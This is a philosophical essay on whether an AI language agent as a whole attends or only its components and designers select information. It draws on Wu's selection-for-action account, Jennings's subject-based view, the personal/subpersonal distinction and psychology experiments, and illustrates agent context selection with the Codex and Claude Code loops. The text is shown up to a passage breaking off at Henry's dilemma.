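# Does an AI agent attend, or does something inside or around it select? Subject-level and subpersonal selection

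## What it means to say that a subject attends

Attention is the selective side of perceiving and thinking. Someone at a party follows one conversation and ignores the others; someone answering a quiz question recalls one fact out of thousands. Psychologists have studied attention intensively since the 1950s, in people and in monkeys, rodents, birds and bees, and they still disagree about what it is. Language agents, AI systems in which a program calls a language model over many steps, add new cases to this disagreement. Components inside the model, search formulas, rules written by programmers, and queries produced by the model all select information in such a system. It is not obvious whether the agent as a whole attends to anything, or whether its parts and its makers do all the selecting.

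Selection is too common to amount to attention on its own. The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, starts with a machine that sorts gumballs by size and a single neuron that responds to one specific stimulus. Both select, but neither pays attention. The philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings, in *The Attending Mind*, adds a coffee filter, which holds back the grounds. She describes a neuron that fires only when light falls on one spot as a filter for location. A series of filters is not enough for attention either, since a whole chain of neurons can fire selectively without affecting what the animal does.

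Making the mechanism more complex does not turn selection into attention either. When each eye receives a different picture, the visual system selects one picture at a time, which psychologists call binocular rivalry. Wu is inclined to count this too as selection without attention. The person benefits by seeing one of the pictures, but she has no part in choosing it. On his view, none of these selections is made by a subject, meaning the whole being that perceives, wants and acts. Subsystems in the brain can help cause a person to attend, but the person is the one who attends.

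### The person and the parts

The vocabulary for this contrast goes back to Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000) quotes the passage in which Dennett separates the level of people, with their sensations and activities, from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Dennett's example was pain. Suppose a cook burns her finger and holds it under the cold tap. She does this because it hurts, she knows where it hurts, and she wants it to stop. That is a complete explanation of its kind. A physiologist can give another, about receptors in the skin, signals in the spinal cord and activity in the cortex, but it is the cook who is in pain and wants it to stop, not any of these parts or events.

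Philosophers have drawn different lessons from this. Hornsby reads Dennett as holding that explanations in terms of persons don't depend on explanations in terms of brains. She denies that brain science will ever re-explain what people do in the way that kinetic theory uses molecules to re-explain what the gas laws explain about a volume of gas. An account of brain events, she argues, leaves out the reasons that make an action understandable. Zoe Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, thinks Dennett mainly wanted to defend the psychologists of the 1960s, who had begun to split a capacity such as depth perception into smaller jobs and assign each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates". Critics said that this was like calling hydrogen wet because water is wet. They also said that an intelligent agent inside the head explains nothing, since its intelligence would have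 to be explained by another agent inside it. Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people for the words to fit, and that the regress stops if each layer of subsystems is less intelligent than the one above, until the lowest layer does work that needs no mental description.

If Drayson is right about this, we need not be mistaken in saying that a brain area or a piece of software selects or evaluates, though we would be mistaken to credit the whole with whatever a part does. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, argues that the distinction sorts descriptions and explanations, and should stay neutral about the states they describe. The same brain state might be both a belief that the shop is open and a certain computational state. So finding a mechanism that does the selecting does not rule out that the person attends, because the person's attending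 might consist in the working of that mechanism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on attention, treats it as an open question whether attention is a mechanism in the brain or something subjects do that a mechanism makes possible.

Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, gives reasons to doubt that consciousness, the obvious test, settles whether a selection is the person's own. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", mostly without knowing that they follow an order, and we still credit them with the skill. She describes an alternative test, integration, on which a capacity belongs to a person if it plays the right role in their behaviour. It is unsettled how much integration this takes and whether reflexes count.

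In an experiment published in 2006, Jiang and colleagues presented nude images to one eye while rapidly changing stimuli occupied the other. Participants reported no experience of the nudes, yet they seemed to attend more closely to male or female figures in line with their gender preferences. One can say that the participants perceived the images and attended to them without being aware of it, or that only a subsystem attended. Drayson suggests that the disagreement is over the standard for attributing something to a person, and hardly at all over the data.

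The word "person" is ambiguous. Some philosophers reserve it for a reflective, rational agent who can answer for her actions, which excludes infants, animals and machines. According to Drayson, most cognitive scientists mean only an individual or a cognitive system, and will ascribe personality traits to a rat or competence in a language to an AI. "Subject" is more neutral. A fact about the subject as a whole is subject-level ("personal-level" in older texts), and a fact about a mechanism inside it is subpersonal.

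### Two balls, two legs, four kicks

Wu holds that selection becomes attention through its connection with action. A subject attends to something when she selects it to guide a response, which Wu calls selection for action. His argument begins with a simple example. A football and a basketball lie in front of you, and you can kick either ball with either leg. This gives you four options, but you can do only one of them at a time.

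Wu uses the term "behavioural space" for the set of possible links between things you could respond to (inputs) and things you could do (outputs). You must settle on one link to do anything at all. This is the Many-Many Problem, named for the many inputs and many outputs. If you kick a football with your left leg, you have settled on the link in which the sight of the football guides that leg. Your selecting the football in this way is your attending to it.

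Ordinary life has far more paths from input to response. With *m* inputs and *n* responses there are *m* × *n* simple links, and every input has many properties, of which only some matter. The kick depends on where the ball is and hardly on its colour. Thinking raises the same problem, except that the inputs are memories instead of things seen. To recall the capital of Germany, you have to use what you know about Germany and set aside what you know about France. Wu does not require any of the inputs to be conscious, so attention on his account can be unconscious.

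A deliberate action also requires that the selection guiding the response serve the agent's intention. Someone who means to hammer in a nail picks out the hammer and the nail because she has that intention, and selections at odds with her aims would produce behaviour that made no sense. Wu calls this requirement the intelligibility constraint. The gumball sorter does not meet it because it has no intentions for its selections to serve. The neuron does not meet it either, though its firing may contribute to something the animal does on purpose. Wu later relaxes the link with intention to allow for attention that a stimulus captures, and he argues that the person selects even the fine spatial detail that guides a hand.

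Laboratory practice gives the account some support. In dichotic listening, which Cherry used in 1953, a participant hears two streams of speech, one in each ear, and repeats one aloud. The Open Encyclopedia's entry, which draws on Wu's later work, points out that such experiments assume that if a subject mentally selects a target in order to perform the task, she attends to it. The entry puts this as a formula in which subject *S* attends in mode *m* (such as looking, listening or remembering) to target *T* in order to give response *R*. The assumption gives only a sufficient condition, so it allows for attention that guides no response. Jennings, who defines attention as mental prioritization by a subject, thinks such attention exists.

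An older explanation of why anyone has to select comes from the psychologist Donald Broadbent. In *Perception and Communication* (1958), he borrowed from telephone-exchange engineering and pictured two systems in series, one with a large capacity that processes everything reaching the senses and one behind it with a much smaller capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, his followers held that a person attends to whatever gets through the bottleneck between the two systems. Jennings objects that limited capacity alone does not distinguish attention from mere filtering, because a coffee filter also passes on less than it receives.

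Wu thinks selection would be necessary even without limits on processing. Even if your brain could work out all four kicks at once, in full detail, you would still have to select, because you could not kick both balls with both legs at the same moment. Limited processing power is only one of the constraints on what an agent can do.

Software engineers usually justify selection by limited capacity. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that models recall information less accurately as their input grows, and describes a limited "attention budget". If Wu is right, larger or better models would not remove the need for selection. An agent that could read everything at once could still do many things with what it had read, but not all of them next.

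### One step of a language agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by writing a program, called a scaffold or harness, that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a program in detail for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The table lists the parts of a typical agent in the order a single step uses them.

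| Part | What happens | Who wrote or trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Files, notes and past messages wait outside the model | The user, other people, or the model on earlier steps |
| Retrieval | A program fetches some of the stored text | Engineers write the search code; the model may write the query |
| Prompt | The scaffold puts together instructions, tool descriptions, fetched text and the user's request | The AI company, the scaffold's engineers and the user |
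| Context window | The text for one call, input and output together, has to fit within a maximum length | The model's developer sets the maximum |
| Model | The model computes what text comes next | The developer trains it |
| Tool call | The model's output asks for an action, such as opening a file, and the scaffold carries it out | The model produces the request; engineers or users supply the tool |
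| Result | The scaffold adds the tool's output to the next prompt | Whoever wrote the file or the program that the tool reached |

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model receives this request along with a lot of other text. OpenAI's server adds a system message. Codex adds instructions suited to the particular model, which the user can replace with a file of her own, and a description of what the agent may do without asking permission. Codex and OpenAI's servers each supply some tools, and the user may have connected others. Her standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, come next, followed by a note of the folder she is working in and then the request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight it should carry.

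The model responds with a tool call, a command that prints the README file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds and ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

Many applications search the stored text before they call the model. They often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, to find the passages closest in meaning to the request. Anthropic's engineers see a shift towards agents that fetch text during the task, using queries the model writes. Their coding agent, Claude Code, does both. It loads an instruction file named CLAUDE.md at the start, whatever the task, and gives the model search tools to find everything else.

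Text also has to leave the context window when it fills up. Claude Code then passes the history to the model for a summary, which keeps details such as design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Work resumes from that summary plus the five files that the agent opened most recently. So the next call to the model receives some text that a trained model selected and some that a programmer's rule selected. Context selection here means any process that determines what enters the context window, stays in it or leaves it.

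### Three questions about any selection

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, offers another way to connect selection with a whole system. In this theory, a limited store makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once, including memory, planning and speech. Attention helps determine what enters the store, and whatever enters becomes conscious. One can adopt the idea of wide availability without the claim about consciousness. Information that can influence almost anything a system does is more plausibly the system's own than information confined to one module. Wu would require more than availability, since he thinks attention involves an actual selection that informs a response.

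Together, his account and Dennett's distinction suggest three questions about a selection, whether in a brain or a computer.

*What response does the selection guide?* Even the gumball sorter's selection guides a response in a minimal sense, because a gumball that fits through the hole ends up in a different bin. In a language agent, the response might be the next word, a tool call or a finished piece of work, and a selection that affects the next word may not affect how the task turns out.

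*Whose goals shape the selection?* The footballer's selection depends on what she herself is trying to do, and it changes when she changes her mind. The sorter's holes were made to the size its owner wanted, and it goes on separating large from small regardless of what anyone now wants. With a language agent, the user's request, the company's instructions, an engineer's rule of thumb and the agent's training can all influence the same choice.

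A claim that an AI agent attends has to specify which entity attends. In the human case, the whole is obviously the person, and the visual system and its neurons are parts of her. For a language agent, there are several candidates: the trained model, a single running conversation of that model (an instance), the character it presents, such as a helpful assistant, and the model together with its scaffold, memory and tools. The word "agent" is not enough to identify which one is meant, because its usage varies. Bolin uses it for the harness, the program that calls the model, while Anthropic defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop.

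## Reaching for a glass: does the person select what guides the hand?

A woman at a table reaches for one of several glasses because she wants a drink. She has picked out that glass, and the sight of it guides her arm. Her hand also has to open to the right width and close in the right place, which takes far more exact information than her intention to reach for the glass contains. She doesn't intend to open her fingers to seventy-one millimetres, and afterwards she couldn't say how far she opened them. Wu, who uses this example, has to ask whether the woman selects these measurements herself or a part of her visual system selects them without her.

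On his account, only a subject attends. If a subsystem alone handles the measurements, then the selection that guides her grip is no more her attention than the firing of a single neuron is. He can't treat the glass as an exception, because nearly every bodily action depends on measurements like these.

Neuroscience makes the worry more concrete. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that vision in primates runs along two streams in the cortex, a ventral stream that mainly serves thought and a dorsal stream that mainly programs accurate movement. They also held that the two streams work together to produce an action. Wu uses this to explain how an intention might affect measurements that are not part of it. The intention influences the ventral stream, which influences the dimensions that the dorsal stream picks up. The woman therefore has some influence over the selection, but that isn't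 enough to make the selection hers.

### Wu's reductio

Wu argues by reductio, deriving a conflict from the view he rejects. S stands for the woman, C for the visual subsystem, and P for the exact spatial properties her hand needs.

1. Suppose that C selects P and S does not. C is not the same thing as S, and C's selecting neither constitutes S's selecting nor suffices for it.
2. C's selection does all the perceptual work that an accurate grasp requires.
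3. Then S's own perceiving of P does not guide her hand. C's registering of P guides it.
4. But S does act on what she perceives. Someone who grasps a glass in plain view is responding to the world as she perceives it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so the supposition in step 1 is false. C's selecting must constitute S's selecting or suffice for it.

If this argument works, the woman attends to P, even if she never notices doing so. Wu adds that if C operated in isolation from her, it would be doubtful whether she was acting. Her arm would reach the glass, but something other than her would control the movement.

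Few people would deny step 4 as a remark about people and glasses, but it is unclear how much of the movement it covers. The woman sees roughly where the glass is and how big it is, which explains why her arm goes left and not right. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that C alone guides the last few millimetres of the movement. Her perceiving would then guide the reach and C's registering would guide the grip, without contradiction. To get a contradiction, Wu needs step 4 to cover P itself. He does state it that way, writing that S performs the action because she selects the appropriate spatial properties, but this is very close to what he set out to prove.

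His reading has some merit. Picking up a glass is a single act, and we credit the woman, not her visual cortex, with doing it neatly. But we can credit someone with a result without crediting her with every process behind it. We credit a sprinter with a fast start, for example, without supposing that she chose the firing rates of her motor neurons.

### Constituting and enabling

Step 5 also has a gap. A process constitutes an activity if the activity consists in it, as a handshake consists in two people clasping hands. A process merely enables an activity if the activity depends on it but consists in something else. For example, the two people have to walk up to each other before they can shake hands, but the walking is not part of the handshake.

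Rejecting step 1 leaves us with the conclusion that S selects P somehow. C's selecting may *be* S's selecting. Or C may work out the size of the glass and so produce a perceptual state of S's, which then guides her hand. In that case C would only have enabled her to attend. Wu's phrase "constitutes or is sufficient for" covers both possibilities, because one event can suffice for another by causing it. Striking a match, for example, may suffice for a fire without constituting it.

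Wu himself treats a similar case as one of enabling. According to Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's feature integration theory, early vision registers features such as colour and shape separately, and a further process has to bind those that belong to one object. Without binding, there would be no objects for anyone to select. Wu accepts that binding is causally necessary for attending to an object, but says that it neither constitutes attending nor suffices for it. Treisman's participants paid attention, since she told them to search a display for a target, but in Wu's view she was studying a process that serves attention.

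Binding and the selection of grip size both happen inside the visual system without the woman noticing, and she needs both to pick up the glass. Wu does not compare them directly, but his account suggests why binding might be only a precondition for her attending, while the selection is her own attending. Binding joins up the features of both the glass and the jug beside it, so it supplies the options without settling which one guides her hand. C's selection of P settles that, and it would have come out differently if she had meant to take the jug, or to push the glass aside with the back of her hand. So a subpersonal selection is a serious candidate for being the subject's own if it picks out what guides her response and if a change in her aims would change it.

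Binding and binocular rivalry fail this test, but passing it doesn't establish constitution. When a manager asks about a client, for example, a secretary might fetch that client's file. The secretary picks out what will guide the manager's decision, and would have fetched a different file if the manager had asked about someone else. But the secretary selected the file, not the manager. Wu points out that C, unlike the secretary, is part of S, but binding also takes place in a part of S. His case therefore has to rest on the combination of C being part of S, responding to S's aims, and picking out what guides S's hand, which makes constitution plausible but doesn't prove it.

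Wu and the philosopher Denis Buehler agree that what a part does can amount to the whole doing something. In *Explicating agency* (2022), Buehler argues that the executive system, a psychological control system inside the individual, constitutes her capacity to guide her visual attention. But he is also one of Wu's most persistent critics, and they disagree about which inner workings count as attending.

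Wu later described attention in a way that relies somewhat less on C. The philosopher Aaron Henry had put a dilemma to him. If selecting is itself an action, it needs an earlier selection, which needs another before it, without end. If selecting is a reflex, the agent plays no part in it. In the online discussion that followed, Wu replied that a person is in many visual states at once, and her intention brings one of them to guide her movement. That state, in that role, is her visual attention to the object, rather than a further action or a device that does the selecting. He also said that his 2014 book *Attention* supersedes the 2011 paper wherever the two conflict.

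On this version, C could merely enable the woman's attending, as long as the state that guides her hand belongs to her. Finding that neuroscientists call C an attentional mechanism would not help settle this. Wu (2025) complains that researchers call too many mechanisms "attention", when attention is what they are trying to explain.

Wu's account may still face another regress. Antonia Peacocke objects in *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) that Wu requires an agent to solve further selection problems, without end, while she carries out an intention. Choosing a grip is one such problem, since deciding to take the glass doesn't settle how to hold it. Wu's best reply is his comparison of an intention to a setting of weights in a neural network. Weights can favour thousands of small selections without a separate decision for each, but Wu would still have to explain why those selections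 are the agent's.

### Whose state is it?

Wu places two requirements on a selection of this kind. The first, in the 2011 paper, is that the inputs to action are intentional states of the subject, which are states about something, such as perceptions, pains and memories. Strictly speaking, the input is her seeing the glass, not the glass itself, because a glass she can't perceive gives her nothing to reach for. Movements count as responses only if such states can guide them, which rules out goose bumps.

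The second requirement, the intelligibility constraint, is that selections must fit the intention, so C has to select the width of the glass and not of the jug. The selections also have to fit one another. In an example Wu borrows from Christopher Peacocke, a driver steers down a narrow street between parked cars. The driver turns the wheel in response to the cars and not the trees, and the looking and the steering fit together because of what the driver is trying to do.

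A selection isn't the subject's own just because it fits her intention. When the woman runs for a bus, her heart speeds up. This suits her purpose and happens because of it, but she hasn't selected anything, because no perceptual state of hers guides her heartbeat. So whether the selection that guides her grip is her own depends heavily on the first requirement, and on whether the exact width of the glass figures in a state of hers or only in a state of C.

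On Wu's view, she doesn't have to be conscious of the width. He cites an experiment by Bridgeman (1975) in which participants pointed at a moving target. The target changed direction while their eyes were making a saccade, a rapid jump from one place to another. The participants did not notice the change, yet their pointing compensated for it. Wu concludes that they attended to the shift without being aware of it. The correction served their intention to point at the target, but the result shows only that information about the shift reached the hand. Someone who thinks a motor subsystem alone made the correction would predict the same pointing.

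Wu's other case, a patient called GY, is harder to explain that way. GY has blindsight: he reports no visual experience in part of his visual field but can respond to things that appear there. Kentridge and colleagues (1999) gave him a standard attention test, in which a cue indicates where a target is likely to appear and the participant reports as fast as possible whether it is there. Cues affected his responses to targets in the blind area much as they affect other people's, even when the cue was a symbol at the centre of the display, which helps only someone who knows what it means. Following instructions and interpreting symbols look like things a person does. But they concern where GY directs his attention, and a defender of the subsystem could still say that the finest details of a grasp are different.

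Buehler's *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* quotes Wu's 2014 book, in which personal-level states are those "to which the agent stands in psychological relations", such as perceiving and remembering. This doesn't settle whether those details are part of a state of the woman's, because the two sides disagree about whether she perceives the glass's exact width or only C registers it.

In Buehler's *Flexible Occurrent Control*, a man walks home from a metro station while reading a newspaper. His motor system matches landmarks at the edge of his vision with his memory of the street, uses the flow of the scene past his eyes to program his steps, and computes his gait from signals about the position of his limbs. Buehler attributes all this to the motor system working well, and says we would not normally describe the walker as selecting any of the information. By that standard, the woman reaching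 for the glass does not select her grip size either.

Other examples suggest, by contrast, that a person's states can guide an action without the person attending to what those states represent. In *Seeing Circles*, Buehler imagines a footballer walking up to take a penalty. Her memory of where the goal is, her peripheral view of the goalkeeper and her sense of her own posture all inform her walking. These states arguably belong to her rather than to a subsystem, yet she seems to be attending to the kick. In the paper on the dilemma, he argues that if any psychological state of the person that feeds into a response counts as attention, then people attend to the visual motion that keeps them balanced and to unnoticed biases that influence their reasoning.

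Wu therefore has to choose between two standards for what counts as the person's own selection. A strict standard counts only what we would ordinarily say she selected, which excludes the selection that guides her grip. A generous standard includes it, but implies that attention is nearly everywhere. Wu accepts the generous standard but requires that a state actually guide the response. Henry Taylor had objected that, under the generous standard, countless background beliefs would count as attended whenever we do anything. Wu replies in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* that most such beliefs are merely available, and that only those a person draws on in acting are objects of attention.

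### Selection for a task

In the same paper Wu defends the sufficient condition behind dichotic listening and similar experiments, that if a subject selects something to guide a response, she attends to it. He does not go further and claim that attention just is selection for action. Researchers apply the same test to bees, crediting them with attention because they respond selectively to a location. Bees have no neocortex, where most researchers look for attention in primates, so the attribution rests on their behavior.

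Buehler denies that psychologists rely on any such principle, citing evidence from the attentional blink. Viewers watch letters or digits flash past at about ten a second. Those who catch one target usually miss a second if it follows roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds later, and the standard explanation is that the first target is still occupying their attention. Joo, Shin and Chong (2009) used a digit as the first target and two groups of circles, shown side by side, as the second. Participants had to judge which group had larger circles on average. They were right 69.0 per cent of the time when they also had to identify the digit, and 68.9 per cent when they could ignore it. The delay between the targets made no difference. Joo and colleagues concluded that the information needed for such judgements remains available without focused attention.

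Buehler reads this as selection for a task without attention. He also cites evidence from the N2pc, a component of the brain's electrical activity recorded at the back of the scalp, which many researchers treat as a sign of attentional selection. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2006) found that it disappeared entirely during the attentional blink when the first task was demanding. But they used coloured squares, and Buehler acknowledges that, to his knowledge, nobody has recorded the N2pc during the circle task. His main claim is modest and doesn't depend on whether the circles receive attention. Psychologists treat selection without attention as a possibility worth testing, so they can't be assuming that it never happens.

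Wu answers that the argument depends on the word "focused". Joo and colleagues contrast focused attention with distributed attention, which takes in a whole group at once, and they say that people judge average size best in the distributed mode. On that reading, the attentional blink affects focused attention but not distributed attention. Buehler had tried to block this reply by arguing that the N2pc marks every kind of visual attentional selection. But researchers obtain the N2pc by subtracting the activity on one side of the head from that on the other, so the display has to differ between left and right. In the usual version of the blink task, everything appears in the centre, so there can be no N2pc even for the first target, which everyone agrees participants attend to.

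That seems a good reply about the N2pc and a fair reading of Joo and colleagues, but Buehler still has a broader objection about method. Psychologists carefully design their tasks so that people can do them only by attending. It doesn't follow that people attend to whatever they use in any task, let alone in walking home or picking up a drink. And if Wu can always call a successful selection "distributed" or "automatic" attention, it's hard to say what result would count against him.

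The circle experiment also tests a different step from the one in doubt in the glass case. Nobody doubts that the participants themselves compared the circles, but there is a dispute over whether their selecting was attending. In the glass case, the doubt is whether the woman selected the measurements at all.

### Stairs, switches and a passing waiter

Some everyday counterexamples are more like reaching for a glass. Cat Saint-Croix describes a person climbing a staircase who perceives the distance between steps and uses it to place her foot. We can tell this because slightly uneven steps make people stumble. The climber is almost never conscious of doing this, and certainly not with the precision that her foot achieves. Saint-Croix concludes that selection for action is not sufficient for attention. Sebastian Watzl gives a similar example of someone who comes home and turns on the light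 in a familiar room without focusing on the switch.

Wu replies to both that people are poor judges of their own automatic attention. The eyes make between one and three saccades a second, or between about 61,000 and 184,000 in a waking day of seventeen hours. Vision scientists treat these movements as shifts of attention, and people notice hardly any of them. So a person's report that she was not attending to the stairs or the switch is weak evidence that she was not. Wu treats a similar case the same way in the blog post *Movements of Mind. Post 2*. A guest at a gala takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter in the middle of a conversation, without meaning to attend to the glass or noticing that she does. Wu thinks she attends to it all the same.

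"Automatic" here does not mean "subpersonal". *On Automaticity and Control*, a post on the same blog, points out that one action can be controlled in some respects and automatic in others. Someone reaching for a cup controls which cup she reaches for, while the detailed motion of her arm is automatic. Buehler agrees that automatic behaviour can belong to the individual, as when people walk, swim or tie their shoelaces.

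This helps more with the guest's wine than with the exact width of her glass. She has clearly picked out the wine, and the only question is whether to call that attention. Wu is more guarded about the light switch. He says the hand needs some representation of where the switch is, and if that representation is the subject's own visual state or memory, there is no good reason to deny that she attends. His sufficient condition depends on the same "if". Someone who thinks that the height of the stairs reaches the climber's foot through a motor subsystem alone can accept the condition and still deny that she attends to the height, because on this view she has not selected it. To persuade them, Wu would need either the reductio or a better account of what makes a visual state the climber's own.

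## A sudden noise: attention that the person does not direct

The woman reaching for a glass and the climber on the stairs are both acting on purpose, and the selections in dispute help them do so. But when a door slams while someone is reading in a quiet room, her attention goes to the noise for a moment whether she likes it or not. A tune can also go round in her head all morning, though she didn't choose to think of it and would like it to stop. If attention is something a subject does, it is odd that it so often seems to happen to her.

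Psychologists call attention endogenous when it follows a person's goals and expectations, and exogenous when a conspicuous stimulus attracts it. Buehler compares the two in *A dilemma for ‘selection-for-action’*. In vision, endogenous attention takes about 300 milliseconds to reach a target, and people can keep it there. Exogenous attention reaches a target in 100 to 120 milliseconds and then fades. People usually can't prevent it, even if they know that the stimulus will disrupt their task. But both kinds make vision faster and more accurate, and they interfere with each other, which suggests that they draw on the same limited resource. It would therefore be awkward to say that only the endogenous kind is really attention.

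People also attend to the wrong thing without a noise to distract them. Wu describes a driver who has decided to pick up milk, which means turning left at the traffic lights, but who turns right towards home out of habit. We would normally say that the driver wasn't paying attention. Yet he steered round the corner, so on Wu's account he must have selected the road to guide his steering, and therefore attended to it. Wu accepts both descriptions, because the driver failed to select what his intention required but did select something else. Wu regards this as a defective form of attention because it breaks the intelligibility constraint, which requires selections to fit the agent's intention.

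So the constraint can apply only to voluntary attention. But Wu used it to exclude the gumball sorter, so if some attention needs no intention, Wu needs another way to exclude the sorter.

### A creature for whom new things look brighter

Wu imagines a creature that perceives several objects at once but has no capacity for attention. All the objects are equally prominent to it. Three are in view, and then a fourth appears. The sudden arrival would capture a person's attention, but the creature simply goes from perceiving three objects to perceiving four.

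Now suppose that new objects briefly look brighter or more vivid in colour to the creature. Wu thinks it still doesn't attend to them, because it has no use for the difference. If you could make one object look clearer than the rest by pressing on your eyeball, you would change how things look, but that alone wouldn't amount to attending to the object.

Wu fills this gap with two conditions. First, the object must be among the inputs that the subject could act on, so it must have a place in her behavioural space, the set of possible links between inputs and responses. This isn't enough, because all four objects might be available to the creature in this way without its attending to one rather than another. Second, the subject must select the object, so that the object guides a response. When a beautiful person crosses the room, your eyes or your thoughts may follow them. When a tune pops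 into your head, the input is a stored memory of the music and the response is your hearing it in your mind. You intend none of this, but in each case one input has guided one response out of many possible ones.

Wu (2011) defines a subject S's attention to an item X at time *t* as S's selection of X in taking a particular path through the behavioural space S has at *t*. This covers both voluntary attention, where S's intentions or other motives constrain the selection, and involuntary attention, where they don't. Wu excludes reflexes because the stimulus in a reflex is available for only one response. The definition presumably excludes the gumball sorter for the same reason, since a small gumball can only drop through the hole.

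On this account, involuntary attention is still the subject's own, but in a weak sense. Her perception or memory guides her response, and other responses are open to her. Such attention is more like humming along to the radio without noticing than deciding to sing.

The second step is the vulnerable one because it requires a response every time. Buehler imagines someone watching traffic at night when a bright advertisement flashes. The person's attention shifts to the advertisement without her eyes moving, then returns to the traffic an instant later. Wu had suggested that someone whose attention is captured might turn towards the object, think about it, keep it in mind, or become conscious of something she had registered unconsciously. Buehler replies that none of these has to happen. The person may have no thought about the advertisement and forget it at once. Stimuli can also attract attention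 without the person ever becoming conscious of them, as Wu himself accepts. Even if one of these responses always occurred, it would seem to be something that happened to her rather than an action.

The woman watching traffic resembles Wu's creature, because the advertisement became more prominent for a moment and she did nothing with it. Wu's argument about the creature implies that she did not attend to the advertisement, while most vision scientists would say that she did. Wu could avoid the conflict by relying only on the weaker claim he defended in 2024, that selecting something for action is sufficient for attending to it. That claim allows that she attended to the advertisement even though it guided no response. But it doesn't explain what makes this a case of attention, or what makes the attention hers.

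### Attention from its source

While Wu asks what attention is for, Jennings defines it by its source, as mental prioritization by a subject. In *The Attending Mind*, she describes a subject as a source of change with causal power of its own, unlike an object, which only receives change and passes it on. In the book's second chapter, *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, she says that selection counts as attention only if the subject directs it or can control it.

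Jennings also denies that action requires attention. She distinguishes attention from automatic forms of selection, which can guide habitual behaviour on their own. She could therefore say, as most of us would, that the driver turned the wheel out of habit while his attention was elsewhere, whereas Wu has to say that the driver attended defectively.

The slamming door is a harder case for Jennings. *Practical Realism about the Self* treats the everyday contrast between "paying" attention and having it "grabbed" as evidence for a self, because someone has to do the paying or suffer the grabbing. But if people can't prevent the first pull of a loud noise, it is hard to see how they control it. Jennings allows that some processes psychologists label "attention" only share features with it. What happens in the first tenth of a second after the bang could be one of these processes, and attention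 proper would begin when the reader listens for what comes next or goes back to her book. This would preserve the idea that attention is something a subject does, but it would exclude some of what psychologists study under that name.

It also depends on there being a subject that can direct anything, which many philosophers and scientists doubt. In *Attention, Mental Causation, and the Self*, Jennings (2020) offers three kinds of evidence that such a subject exists.

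The experiential evidence is that we seem to direct our attention by effort, and to change our behaviour by doing so. For example, a child trying not to eat a marshmallow looks away from it. The behavioural evidence is that observers can tell effortful from effortless attention in other people, and psychologists have refined the methods for telling them apart. In ordinary life, people rely on this difference too. Advertisers use bright colours and sudden movement to grab attention, while teachers who want pupils to attend try to show them why the lesson matters to them.

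When a stimulus attracts attention, the neural signals run forward from the senses and are fast and local. When a person directs her attention, feedback from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part. This feedback arrives later, which leaves time for a wider area of the brain to contribute. Jennings connects this with brain rhythms, in which slower waves tend to be larger. A large, slow wave can limit the effect of small, fast ones to certain moments in its cycle, so activity across the brain can control the effects of local activity. She cites Buschman and Miller (2007), who found that slower rhythms accompany attention under executive control.

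Jennings identifies the subject with this large-scale pattern of activity. She thinks the pattern is made up of interests, which are tendencies to seek out certain stimuli and respond to them in certain ways. When two interests conflict, such as the child's wish to eat the marshmallow and the wish to wait, the subject resolves the conflict by backing the one that fits better with all its other interests. To be a subject, the pattern must also belong to a body that has limits and lives in a world, which gives the interests a purpose. Jennings borrows the term "contextual emergence" for this relation, in which the parts are necessary for the whole but produce it only in the right context.

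### What a sceptic would say

A sceptic can challenge each kind of evidence. Our experience of control is unreliable. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) had participants share control of a process with another person. Participants took more credit for the outcome when the experimenters had led them to think of it at the right moment. Benjamin Libet (1985) found brain activity that predicted a choice before the person reported making it.

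Jennings replies that we can be wrong about what the self did without being wrong that there is a self, just as we can be wrong about other things that exist. She points out that Libet's participants could still veto the act, and later researchers have argued that the apparent build-up is partly an artefact of how he analysed his recordings. These replies are fair, but they show only that the experiments don't disprove a self with causal power. The sceptic can still say that the feeling of effort is weak evidence for such a self.

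The sceptic can accept that paying attention differs in behaviour from having it grabbed, and explain the difference by two sets of mechanisms. The psychologist Harold Pashler held that attention in perception needs no central controller. The philosopher Jonardon Ganeri, drawing on Buddhist thought, argues that attention organises experience around a centre, but that nobody at the centre does the organising. Others raise the old worry about a homunculus, an intelligent agent inside the head. Jennings takes the subject to be a pattern across the whole brain, so she doesn't need a little person in the prefrontal cortex, though she still has to show that the pattern has power of its own.

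The sceptic has a strong case here, because a slow rhythm limiting the effects of a fast one looks like one physical process in the brain influencing another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued more generally that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a separate mental cause would add nothing. Jennings follows Lynne Rudder Baker in replying that the sufficient cause may include the body and its surroundings as well as the neurons. The self would then not reduce to the neurons, but it would not be supernatural either.

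That position is coherent, but the sceptic can accept the wider physical cause and still ask why it should be called a "subject". Jennings's answer is mainly practical. We hesitate at a crossing even when we know that the driver has seen us, because we believe it is up to the driver whether to stop. So much of our behaviour depends on this belief that we would need a very good reason to give it up. The neural findings support a difference in scale between two kinds of selection, but calling the larger-scale kind the work of a self also requires this practical argument.

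### Henry's dilemma

Wu and Jennings agree that the subject contributes something to attention. Henry asks what kind of contribution this is and raises a dilemma for Wu, who holds that every action requires the agent to select something and that all behaviour is either action or reflex. Henry argues that if both claims are true, nobody ever acts. If selecting is an action, it requires another selection, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent doesn't do the selecting.

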